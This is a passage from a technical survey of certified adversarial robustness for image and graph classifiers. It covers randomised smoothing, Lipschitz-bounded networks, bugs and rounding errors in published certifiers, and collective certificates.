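Even if all n copies receive the same class, the true probability may be slightly below one. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit on that probability is then α^(1/n), which caps the radius. The table gives radii as multiples of σ, with α = 0.1%.

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% of copies agree | Radius if all copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
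| 1,000 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 2.31σ | 4.35σ |

With unlimited samples, the middle column would reach 2.33σ and the right-hand column would have no limit. Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times as much computation and raises the cap by only 14%. Published curves of certified accuracy therefore drop abruptly to zero at about 3.8σ, the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify, although the smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond it.

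Certification is slow mainly because of the sampling. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics processor, so the full set of 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 hours. Predicting without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies. With that many copies, the classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

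Many users could certify with far fewer copies too. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly shrinks the radius by only about 20% at the same confidence. They explain this with a normal approximation, in which the expected radius is roughly

σΦⁱ(p − z√(p(1 − p)/n)), with Φⁱ standing for Φ⁻¹,

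where z is about 3.1 for a confidence of 99.9%. The error in p falls with the square root of n, so the first thousand copies do most of the work. The loss is largest for images on which nearly all copies agree, because their radii are close to the cap.

Fixing the budget in advance reduces the number of samples needed even further. With σ = 0.5 and a budget of 0.5, the lower limit on p has to exceed Φ(1), or 84.1%. If 95 of 100 copies agree, the limit is already 84.4%. The other 99,900 copies would enlarge the radius, but the image is already certified at this budget. As with bisection, an operator who starts from a target rate can use most of the samples on the images near the relevant quantile.

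### Choosing the noise level

The radius is σ times a function of p. For a fixed p, more noise increases the radius, but it also hides the content of the image and lowers p. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three noise levels. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly and certified at each L2 radius.

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
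|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Some of the zeros come from the sampling cap, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5.

The best σ depends on the target error rate. For a target of 35%, only the network with σ = 0.25 has a guaranteed budget, because the other two misclassify more than 35% of images even without an attack. For a target of 65%, σ = 0.5 is best, with a budget of at least 1.0. For 85%, σ = 1.0 is best, with a budget of at least 2.5. An operator can't simply pick the best σ for each image, because the proof requires the same σ for the original and attacked images, and choosing it per image might give them different values.

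These numbers were unusually high for 2019. Interval training had certified about 6% of ImageNet images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, at an L∞ budget of 1/255. On CIFAR-10, smoothing a large network also certified more images at every L2 radius than the best earlier method, a later version of Wong and Kolter's method. When both methods used the same small architecture, smoothing still certified more images at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to smoothing's looser constraints on the base model, which only has to classify noisy images well. Training for a convex bound had pushed many of the earlier network's weights to zero.

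However, that requires training the network on noisy images. With σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector for an ImageNet photograph has an L2 length of 194, far more than any radius in the table, so the noisy images are unlike anything in a training set of clean photographs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares smoothed networks trained with and without noise at this σ. The network trained with noise correctly classified and certified 56.5% of ImageNet images at radius zero, compared with 0.4% for the one trained without it.

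### Removing the noise first

In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which avoids the need to train the classifier on noisy images. They put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The smoothing theorem holds for any base model, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier combined. A poor denoiser lowers p but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

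In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. This training covers many noise levels. They rescaled the noisy image to match the level corresponding to σ, removed all the estimated noise in a single step and passed the result to a classifier. Both networks were pretrained and needed no further training. The combination certified 71% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 54% at 1.0, compared with 49% and 37% in 2019. Part of this gain comes from using a much stronger classifier than ResNet-50. Each vote now also requires a pass through a large diffusion model.

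Lin and colleagues' comparison includes UCAN, a 2025 method that varies the strength of the noise between pixels. With σ = 0.5, they report certified accuracies for UCAN of 58.9% at radius 0.5 and 50.1% at radius 1.0. An ensemble of ordinary smoothed networks reached 50.1% and 39.6%. The 2022 diffusion result, which their comparison leaves out, is higher than UCAN's at both radii, although Carlini and colleagues chose the best σ for each radius and used a different classifier. Noise of unequal strength protects an ellipsoid around the image instead of a ball, so a single radius does not fully describe UCAN's guarantee.

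### What high dimension does to L∞ budgets

The L2 formula does not include the number of pixel values, d, but converting an L2 radius into an L∞ budget means dividing it by √d, as with the digit image in the first section. For an ImageNet photograph √d is 388, so a certified L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L∞ budget of only 0.0013, a third of one brightness step.

An L∞ budget of 1/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.52. The 2019 classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies close to 29% of images at that radius, well above the result of interval training. The common budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, σ would have to be at least 3.2. That is about three times the full brightness range, and hardly any image could remain recognisable under that much noise.

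Smoothing can be compared directly with other methods on CIFAR-10, whose images are smaller. For these images, an L∞ budget of 2/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.43, and one of 8/255 to 1.74. Cohen and colleagues certified 43% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 14% at 1.5, so their classifier certifies at least 43% at 2/255 and at most 14% at 8/255. The best interval-based networks certify 65% at 2/255, and SortNet certifies 40% at 8/255. Smoothing is therefore a poor choice for L∞ budgets on small images, where other methods can run.

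Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues worked out the case of uniform noise between −γ and γ in every pixel, where the L∞ radius is

2γ − 2γ(1.5 − p)^(1/d).

In the best case, p = 1, this radius is about 1.4γ/d. On an ImageNet photograph, a radius of one brightness step would require γ to be more than 400 times the full brightness range. Gaussian noise does much better because its radius shrinks as 1/√d rather than 1/d. In 2020 Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that no distribution can do much better than Gaussian noise, because any noise that guarantees an L∞ radius for every base model needs a standard deviation of the order of the radius times √d in almost every pixel.

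The qualification "for every base model" matters because a certifier that uses more information about the base model than its success rate can exclude the half-space and prove a larger radius. Lee and colleagues did this for decision trees, whose structure is simple enough to analyse. Doing the same for a large image network would require analysing its internals, which smoothing was meant to avoid.

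Cohen and colleagues argue that randomised smoothing stays useful for large images because the certified L2 radius can grow with resolution. Suppose we enlarge an image from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels. Each old pixel becomes a block of 16, so the same visible change has four times the L2 length, and a fixed radius protects against less. But averaging over each block divides the noise by four. A network can therefore tolerate four times as much noise without losing more information, and the certified radius can grow by the same factor.

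### Stopping early, or replacing the vote

Most of the 100,000 runs are unnecessary for images whose result is clear early on. But stopping as soon as the limit looks good would break the guarantee, because the Clopper–Pearson limit is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Václav Voráček's 2024 method uses confidence sequences, which are limits that remain valid whenever sampling stops. In Lin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, this cut the time per image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 45.6%, against 45.4% with the full sample. Every certificate still comes from runs of the real base model, so the guarantee is the same kind as before.

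*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, a surrogate, to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean image. It first runs the full vote on every training image, then trains the surrogate to reproduce the vote shares. At deployment, one pass through the surrogate gives a predicted class and an estimate of p.

The estimate can be too high, so Park and colleagues subtract a fixed offset, set on separate calibration images. For each of these images, they run the vote on the surrogate's chosen class, compute a Clopper–Pearson limit and record how far the surrogate's estimate exceeds it. The offset is a high quantile of these differences. For a new image from the same source, the reduced estimate is then a lower bound on the real p with a chosen probability. If the bound is above one half, the surrogate's class also wins the real vote, and the result stays the same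 within the corresponding radius.

This guarantee covers the real smoothed network, but it is weaker than the original for individual images. Cohen and colleagues' certificate is pointwise, meaning that the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for any image. The surrogate's guarantee is marginal. It holds on average over new images, so the surrogate may still be wrong every time on some type of image.

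Park and colleagues' main results use a confidence of only 75%, for the surrogate and for the votes it is compared with.

| Images | Certified at radius 0 by the vote, 10,000 runs | Certified at radius 0 by the surrogate, one run |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% |

The agreement is good, but a marginal guarantee of 75% allows false bounds on a quarter of all images, and on Tiny ImageNet the surrogate correctly certified barely more than a quarter. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out that most of these certificates are false. Higher confidence requires a larger offset, which lowers every radius. The preparation also saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 queries compared with the full vote, or about 200,000 compared with methods that stop early.

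If the operator returns the surrogate's answer instead of running the vote, the protection against attacks is lost. The certificate at a clean image guarantees that the vote would give the same answer on an attacked version. The surrogate is an ordinary network, so an attacker can search for a nearby image that changes its answer or makes it overestimate p. The calibration does not cover such images because they do not come from the same source as the calibration set. The surrogate is still useful for estimating certified accuracy quickly.

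Lin and colleagues' own method, LBS, needs neither training with noise nor repeated runs of the network. It approximates the network near the image by a linear function and uses this to work out how Gaussian noise would spread the class scores. It then replaces the result with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. LBS draws 100,000 samples from it, finds the share in which the predicted class has the highest probability, and puts the Clopper–Pearson limit on that share into Cohen and colleagues' formula. This takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 58.2% at a radius of 0.5 and describe the guarantee as formal.

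The LBS guarantee does not cover the real network, because the Clopper–Pearson limit accounts for random error in drawing from the Dirichlet distribution but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's behaviour under noise. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet step is accurate when the scores vary little, but their result contains an unspecified constant that is not included in the radius. They prove no bound on the error of the linear approximation. They justify it for small perturbations, but the noise on an ImageNet photograph has a length of 194 at σ = 0.5. The Dirichlet shares also cannot be certified as a new smoothed classifier, because the smoothing theorem applies to one fixed base model averaged over noise, and LBS builds a new approximation at each image.

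The CIFAR-10 results suggest the error is large. For a network without noise training, direct sampling at σ = 0.5 certified 8.4% of images at radius zero, slightly below chance. LBS, also without noise training, certified 75.2% at a radius of 1.0. A radius of 1.0 at this σ requires the network to give the right class on at least 97.7% of noisy copies. If both figures describe the same network, as the training details suggest, most of the LBS certificates are false.

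An operator can test any surrogate by running the base model a few thousand times on noisy copies of randomly selected images. A claimed radius R implies that the base model gives the predicted class on at least a share Φ(R/σ) of noisy copies, so these runs will reveal large overestimates of the radius.

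## Lipschitz-bounded networks and the mistakes found in certifiers

Randomised smoothing may need 100,000 runs of a network to certify one image. If the network's scores can change only slowly as the image changes, one run is enough, because the margin between the top two scores on the unaltered image gives a certified radius. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, trained such networks and certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for smoothing. The mathematics behind this certificate is simple and correct, but their published program could still certify decisions that were not robust.

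### From a margin to a radius

A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d moves its list of class scores by at most L·d. Both distances here are L2. An attacker with budget ε can therefore move the scores by at most Lε in total. The most damaging move lowers the winning score and raises the runner-up by the same amount t. This move has length √2·t, so t is at most Lε/√2, and the margin falls by at most 2t = √2·Lε. The decision can't change while the margin is larger than that, which gives the radius

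r = margin / (√2·L).

With a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. At that distance, the winner's score could fall by 0.3 and the runner-up's could rise by 0.3, producing a tie. For a detector with a single score, the radius is the score divided by L, without the factor of √2.

Leino and colleagues build this test into the network as an extra class, "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus the most that the margin could fall within ε. If the two highest scores are 1.0 and 0.4, again with L = 1, the extra class scores 0.82 at ε = 0.3, so the original prediction is certified. At ε = 0.5 the extra class has the highest score, 1.11, and the prediction is not certified. "Not certified" is never the correct label in the training data, so ordinary training pushes the network towards large margins and a small L.

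### Why ordinary networks get useless radii

A linear layer stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, and a ReLU never increases a distance. The product of all the layers' spectral norms is therefore a valid L for the whole network.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and after a ReLU the next layer multiplies the first value by 0.1 and the second by 10. Together they leave positive inputs unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 100. Ten such pairs in a row still have a true constant of 1, while the product is 10²⁰. For a margin of 0.6, the product gives a certified radius of about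 4 × 10⁻²¹, while the true constant gives 0.42.

The product is exact for the two-unit detector from earlier sections. Its first layer stretches every direction by √2, so the direction that the second layer stretches most has already been stretched by the full √2. The product is √2 · √2 = 2, and dividing the score of 0.5 by it gives an L2 radius of 0.25, which is the true radius.

Many ordinary networks are steep, so a better estimate of L would not be enough to give them useful guarantees. Brau and colleagues started from one CIFAR-10 image and moved towards the decision boundary of a standard 56-layer network. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero over a distance of about 0.07. In a network with L = 1, an attacker would have to move the image a distance of at least 7.2 to remove the same margin.

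Training for a small L helps with both problems. On CIFAR-10, the product for Leino and colleagues' network was 15.8, several orders of magnitude below that of an ordinary network. A search for the steepest slope found one of 11.0, so the product was at most about 44% too high. Leino and colleagues calculate that using 11.0 instead of 15.8 would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, but a figure found by search is not a safe bound.

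The slopes near the test images were lower still, at about 3.7 on average. Leino and colleagues prove that any advantage from using a separate constant for each image can disappear. If one network certifies a finite set of inputs with local constants, another network exists that certifies them all with a single global constant. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find that second network.

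### Layers that keep L at 1

Most later networks fix L at 1 by design. The simplest way is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm, but this also shrinks every other direction, so much of the signal can fade over many layers. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they only rotate or reflect their input, which preserves its length. The product of their norms is therefore exactly 1.

Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe several remedies. A penalty in the loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality without guaranteeing it. Other methods train unrestricted parameters and convert them into an orthogonal matrix at every step. For a two-by-two matrix, one such conversion turns a single number into the angle of a rotation. A third approach changes the optimiser so that each update to an orthogonal matrix produces another orthogonal matrix.

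In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) take this last route and train networks with up to two billion parameters. Convolutions are the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, but Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

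The activation function also matters. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but discards negative values. Leino and colleagues got better results by sorting values in pairs, and LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by itself. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

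### What the networks certify

The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy as percentages, with certified accuracy at three L2 budgets. A budget of 36/255, or 0.141, allows a change of 36 brightness steps in one pixel value. BRONet is a 2025 network by Bo-Han Lai and colleagues. "Generated" means that the training data included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Images | Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
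|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Leino and colleagues, 2021 | 77.0 | 58.4 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| TinyImageNet | Leino and colleagues, 2021 | 35.5 | 22.4 | – | – |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
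| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, generated | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, extra data raised certified accuracy more than the new architecture did. Generated images added 7.7 points to BRONet at 36/255, while LipNeXt without them scored 2.6 points higher than BRONet.

Smoothing still certifies far more images at large radii. At an L2 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing with a diffusion model certifies 54% of images. LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, up from 14.2% for the earlier Lipschitz network in Hu and colleagues' comparison. Interval training remains better for L∞ budgets on small images. On CIFAR-10, an L2 certificate needs a radius slightly above 108/255 to cover an L∞ budget of 2/255, so the best LipNeXt network certifies at most 55.8% of images at that budget, compared with 65% for interval-based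 methods.

One pass over a test set gives a certified radius for each image, computed from its margin. The list of radii gives both forms of certificate: the error bound at any budget, and the largest budget at which a target error rate is guaranteed. The best CIFAR-10 network has an error of 7.3% on clean images, and certified errors of 18.3% at a budget of 0.141 and 31.4% at 0.282. Its guaranteed budget for a target of 20% is therefore between 0.141 and 0.282, and the full list of margins would give the exact figure. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compute both forms in this way for networks that label every pixel, in under 0.1 seconds per image.

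As with interval training, the ε used in training limits which targets a network can meet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for a budget of 1.0, but it misclassifies 59% of clean images, so it cannot meet a target of 50%.

### Three flaws in a published certifier

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that tied scores, small weights and rounding could each make the program of Leino and colleagues issue false certificates.

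To certify a decision, the program has to compare the winning class with every other class. It excluded the winner by removing every class whose score equalled the highest score, so it also removed any rival that tied with the winner. A tie puts the input on the decision boundary, where the true radius is zero. If all the classes tied, no rivals were left and the program certified the decision at every budget. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that someone who knows the weights can find such inputs for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

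This flaw would barely affect test results, since ordinary images almost never produce exact ties. It matters when an attacker supplies the input and the system accepts whatever the program certifies.

An error in the calculation of L had much larger effects. The program estimated each spectral norm by the power method, which repeatedly applies a layer and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction the layer stretches most. After every step, the program divided the vector by its length plus a tiny constant, to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights were small, this constant was no longer negligible and made the estimate too low.

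Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an ordinary MNIST network. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves every decision unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 budget of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true worst-case error was at least 86.8%.

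In networks with extremely small weights, rounding alone could turn the estimate of L into zero, which makes every radius infinite.

Correcting the code would not make the power method safe, because it approaches the spectral norm from below. If it stops early, L is too small and every certified radius is too large. The underestimate does no harm during training, as long as a safe method computes L for the finished network.

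### A machine-checked replacement

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification. Their specification requires that whenever the program outputs "certified", no input within ε of the original input receives a different decision.

Their program uses Gram iteration to compute an upper bound on a matrix's spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares the spectral norm. After n such multiplications, the program takes the Frobenius norm of the result and then the square root n times. This always gives an upper bound, and the excess shrinks quickly as n grows. For a matrix with 128 rows and columns, the bound can start at 11.3 times the spectral norm, but after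 eleven rounds it is at most 0.12% too high. The program works with exact fractions, shortens them after each round to save time, and adds a bound on the resulting error.

| Images and L2 budget | Time to compute L | Certified accuracy | Change from the unverified program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40% | −0.01 points |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.54% | −0.03 points |
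| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95% | −0.22 points |

The program computes L once per network, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds. Using the verified bound hardly lowers certified accuracy. On MNIST, the program certified 95.74% of decisions as stable, and attacks showed that the true share is at most 1.72 points higher.

The restriction to simple networks reduces accuracy far more. The program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and the CIFAR-10 network of this kind had a clean accuracy of 57.7%. The best unverified network at the time had a certified accuracy of 78.1% at the same budget.

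The machine-checked proof also depends on assumptions. Tobler and colleagues assumed a few standard facts of linear algebra without proving them, and they treated the network as if it computed with exact real numbers.

### Proofs in real arithmetic, networks in floating point

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples in the gap between a computed radius and the true one. For linear classifiers, where the formula for the radius is exact, they counted successes in two ways. The lenient count measures the perturbation's size in ordinary floating point, which can round it down, while the strict count uses an upper bound on the true size.

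| Certificate | Model | Successful attacks, lenient | Successful attacks, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear formula | Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Exact linear formula | Linear digit classifiers | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Branch and bound (β-CROWN) | Network with one hidden unit | 2.6% | – |
| Mixed-integer program | Ordinary network, 100 hidden units | 15.83% | – |
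| Randomised smoothing | Network with 100 hidden units | 0.05% to 21.11% | – |

These shares overstate the risk at an ordinary fixed budget. For the two neural-network verifiers, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example just beyond the decision boundary, then tested whether the verifier would certify the image at exactly that distance. When the budget is chosen in advance, few images have their nearest adversarial example so close to the limit of that budget.

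The smoothing result is also weak evidence about rounding. The highest rate, 21.11%, came from votes over only 100 noisy copies. With 10,000 copies at the same noise level, the rate fell to 4.79%, which suggests that many of the successes were random errors in the vote. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of rounding from these random errors.

The violations can be tiny. One digit image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925, and the successful perturbation was smaller by one unit in the last digit. But the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the values. A linear classifier constructed with inputs in the billions had an error of about 1,000 in its radius. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is therefore not a safe fix. Jin and colleagues constructed a classifier that they attacked successfully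 even after subtracting 0.1.

They propose rounded interval arithmetic instead. Each number becomes a range, every operation rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and the certifier returns the lower end of the final range as the radius. On random linear classifiers, this reduced successful attacks to zero. They did not test it on neural networks or report how much running time it adds.

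A Lipschitz certificate usually understates the true radius, and this slack might absorb the rounding errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on the machine-checked certifier. For normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, a search found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. It found none among the test images at the usual budgets.

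Murray tampered with the weights by adding a very large constant inside each network and subtracting it again in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two cancel almost completely, and L stays the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at a budget of 0.3. At least 24 of those images had adversarial examples within the budget. On CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

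A larger L can't fix this, because rounding can make a score jump between two almost identical inputs. Murray keeps the L of the exact network and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the budget. Certified accuracy fell only slightly on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding in higher precision before deployment recovered most of the loss. Certification still takes milliseconds per input. The new program also computes L in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic with a bound on the error, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions.

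Murray compared the new certifier with ERAN, the only other public verifier for networks of this size that accounts for rounding. The new certifier verified more images on four of five datasets, nearly tied on the fifth, and was more than ten times faster. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that produced these results is separate Python code that has not been machine-checked.

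### Reporting each form when the program may be wrong

An error in L affects the entire curve. If the true constant is twice the value in the formula, every certified radius is twice as large as it should be. The error bound reported for ε then holds only for ε/2, and correcting the mistake halves the guaranteed budget for every target. A report should therefore say how the program obtained L and whether the method guarantees an upper bound. Layers described as orthogonal may be only approximately so. LipNeXt, for example, trains in 16-bit arithmetic and restores exact orthogonality only once per pass through the training data. If the norm of each of 100 matrices exceeded 1 by 0.1%, the excess would compound to about 10%, so a certifier should measure the stored weights instead of assuming L = 1.

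The margin threshold should include an allowance for rounding error. Let D be an upper bound on the combined rounding error in the margins of the original and the attacked input. For an error bound at a fixed ε, an input should count as an error unless it is correctly classified and its margin exceeds √2·Lε + D. Ties therefore count as errors.

For a guaranteed budget, the program computes each radius as (margin − D)/(√2·L) and rounds it down before sorting the list. With a margin of 0.6, L = 1 and D = 0.01, the radius drops from 0.424 to 0.417. D can grow with the budget, so the program should compute D for the largest budget in the report and cap the radii at that budget.

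A guaranteed budget found by bisection with a complete verifier is more vulnerable to rounding errors than an error bound at a preset ε. Bisection moves the budget towards the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and Jin and colleagues' attacks succeeded near that distance. Reporting a slightly smaller budget lowers the risk of a false guarantee, but only a verifier that accounts for rounding can rule it out.

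Both forms should also specify the exact weights, the number format of the deployed network and which parts of the certifier are machine-checked. When Murray ran the same normally trained networks in 16-bit arithmetic, the false certificates appeared at radii of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic. An operator who converts a certified network to a smaller number format therefore has to certify it again.

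## One budget spent on many inputs

The error bounds in the earlier sections assume that the attacker can use the full budget on every input separately. This assumption fits a malware author who prepares each file individually, but it is too pessimistic when one set of changes has to work against many decisions at once, because a change that defeats one decision may do nothing against another. A joint certificate uses this fact to bound how many decisions can fail together.

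### One graph, many predictions

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's attributes and those of its neighbours. In *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2021), Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues consider an attacker who edits the graph, for example by deleting attributes. All the predictions come from the same edited graph, so the attacker can't choose a different set of edits for each node.

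Suppose that flipping four predictions takes 1, 2, 3 and 4 edits respectively, and that each edit counts toward flipping only one prediction. An attacker with 5 edits can flip any one of the four, so separate certificates guarantee none of them. But flipping two takes at least 3 edits and flipping three takes at least 6, so the attacker can flip at most two at once. The joint certificate therefore guarantees that at least two predictions stay unchanged, though it doesn't identify which two.

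| Predictions allowed to fail | Guaranteed budget, separate certificates | Guaranteed budget, joint certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 edits | 0 edits |
| 1 | 1 edit | 2 edits |
| 2 | 2 edits | 5 edits |
| 3 | 3 edits | 9 edits |

An attacker needs some minimum budget to make each prediction fail. If k predictions may fail, the separate budget is one less than the (k + 1)th smallest of these minimums, and the joint budget is one less than the sum of the k + 1 smallest. When no failure is allowed, the joint budget is no larger than the separate budget, because the attacker can put the whole budget into the weakest prediction.

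In practice, the number of edits counted against the budget for each prediction comes from a base certificate, an ordinary certificate for that single prediction. Schuchardt and colleagues obtain base certificates from randomised smoothing with discrete noise, or from a relaxation of the network's activation functions. For prediction n, the number is pₙ, the smallest number of edits at which the base certificate can no longer guarantee the result.

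A network with two layers classifies a node using only nodes at most two links away. This neighbourhood is the prediction's receptive field. Edits outside it have no effect on the prediction, so only the edits inside count towards pₙ. Let bₘ be the number of edits at node m and r the attacker's total budget. Let tₙ be 1 if prediction n may fall and 0 if it is safe. An optimiser then looks for the edits that maximise the sum of all tₙ, subject to

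For every n, the sum of bₘ over the nodes m in the receptive field of n must be at least pₙtₙ, and the sum of bₘ over all nodes must be at most r.

An edit where several receptive fields overlap counts toward flipping each of their predictions. If the predictions that take 3 and 4 edits to flip shared a node, 4 edits there might flip both, and a fifth edit could flip the prediction that takes only one. The joint certificate would then guarantee only one of the four predictions. If all four depended on the same nodes, it would be no better than separate certificates.

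This is a mixed-integer program, and solving it exactly on the Cora citation graph took up to 94 hours for budgets of at most 12 deletions. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore let the variables take fractional values. The bound stays valid because this only adds to the attacker's options. In the example with 5 edits, the attacker could then flip two predictions and two-thirds of another, or 2.67 in total. The true number is whole, so at most two predictions can flip. Where they could run both versions, the certified shares differed by at most 4.3%. The relaxed program took 0.29 seconds on Citeseer, a graph of 2,110 papers, and 336 seconds on PubMed, which has 19,717.

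On Cora-ML, separate certificates guarantee that at least half the predictions stay the same for up to 6 attribute deletions, while the joint certificate guarantees this for up to 39. Both numbers are guaranteed budgets for a target rate of 50%, but here a failure is a changed prediction, whether or not the original was correct.

Schuchardt and colleagues' headline result is a larger gain on Citeseer, where the "average certifiable radius" rises from 7.18 to 351.73 deletions. This is an average over budgets, weighted by the share of nodes certified at each, so a typical node doesn't necessarily withstand 351 deletions. For the four predictions above, the same average rises from 1 to 3.15, while the guaranteed budget for one failure only doubles.

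The joint program can also include limits that the base certificates don't model. If the attacker controls only a few nodes and can delete only a limited number of links at each, the certified share eventually stops falling as the total budget grows. The advantage over separate certificates disappears if the attacker can add a link between any two nodes, because the attacker can then bring any node into any receptive field.

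Separate counting is still used for attacks on training data. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the training labels or links into groups, train one network on each group and let the networks vote. One changed label can corrupt only one vote, so a node's prediction withstands about half as many changes as its lead in votes. This method assumes the attacker can spend the full budget on every node, so a joint count could prove more. Suppose three networks vote on three nodes, and each prediction wins two to one with a different pair of networks in the majority. Separate certificates cannot guarantee any of these predictions against one changed label. But the change can corrupt only one network, and each network belongs to only two of the three majorities, so at least one prediction is safe.

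A list of certified radii is not enough for a joint certificate, because a radius limits the size of a change but doesn't specify its location or direction. In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) point out that if every base certificate is a ball around the same input, a single change of size ε can fall outside every ball with a radius smaller than ε, so the joint count equals the separate one. Their method smooths each output with less noise on the parts of the input that matter most to it and more noise elsewhere. The resulting certificates reflect how sensitive each output is to each part, so the attacker has to divide the budget between parts. This also works for image networks in which every output depends slightly on the whole picture.

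### The same change on every image

A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every input. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents the first certificate designed for this threat.

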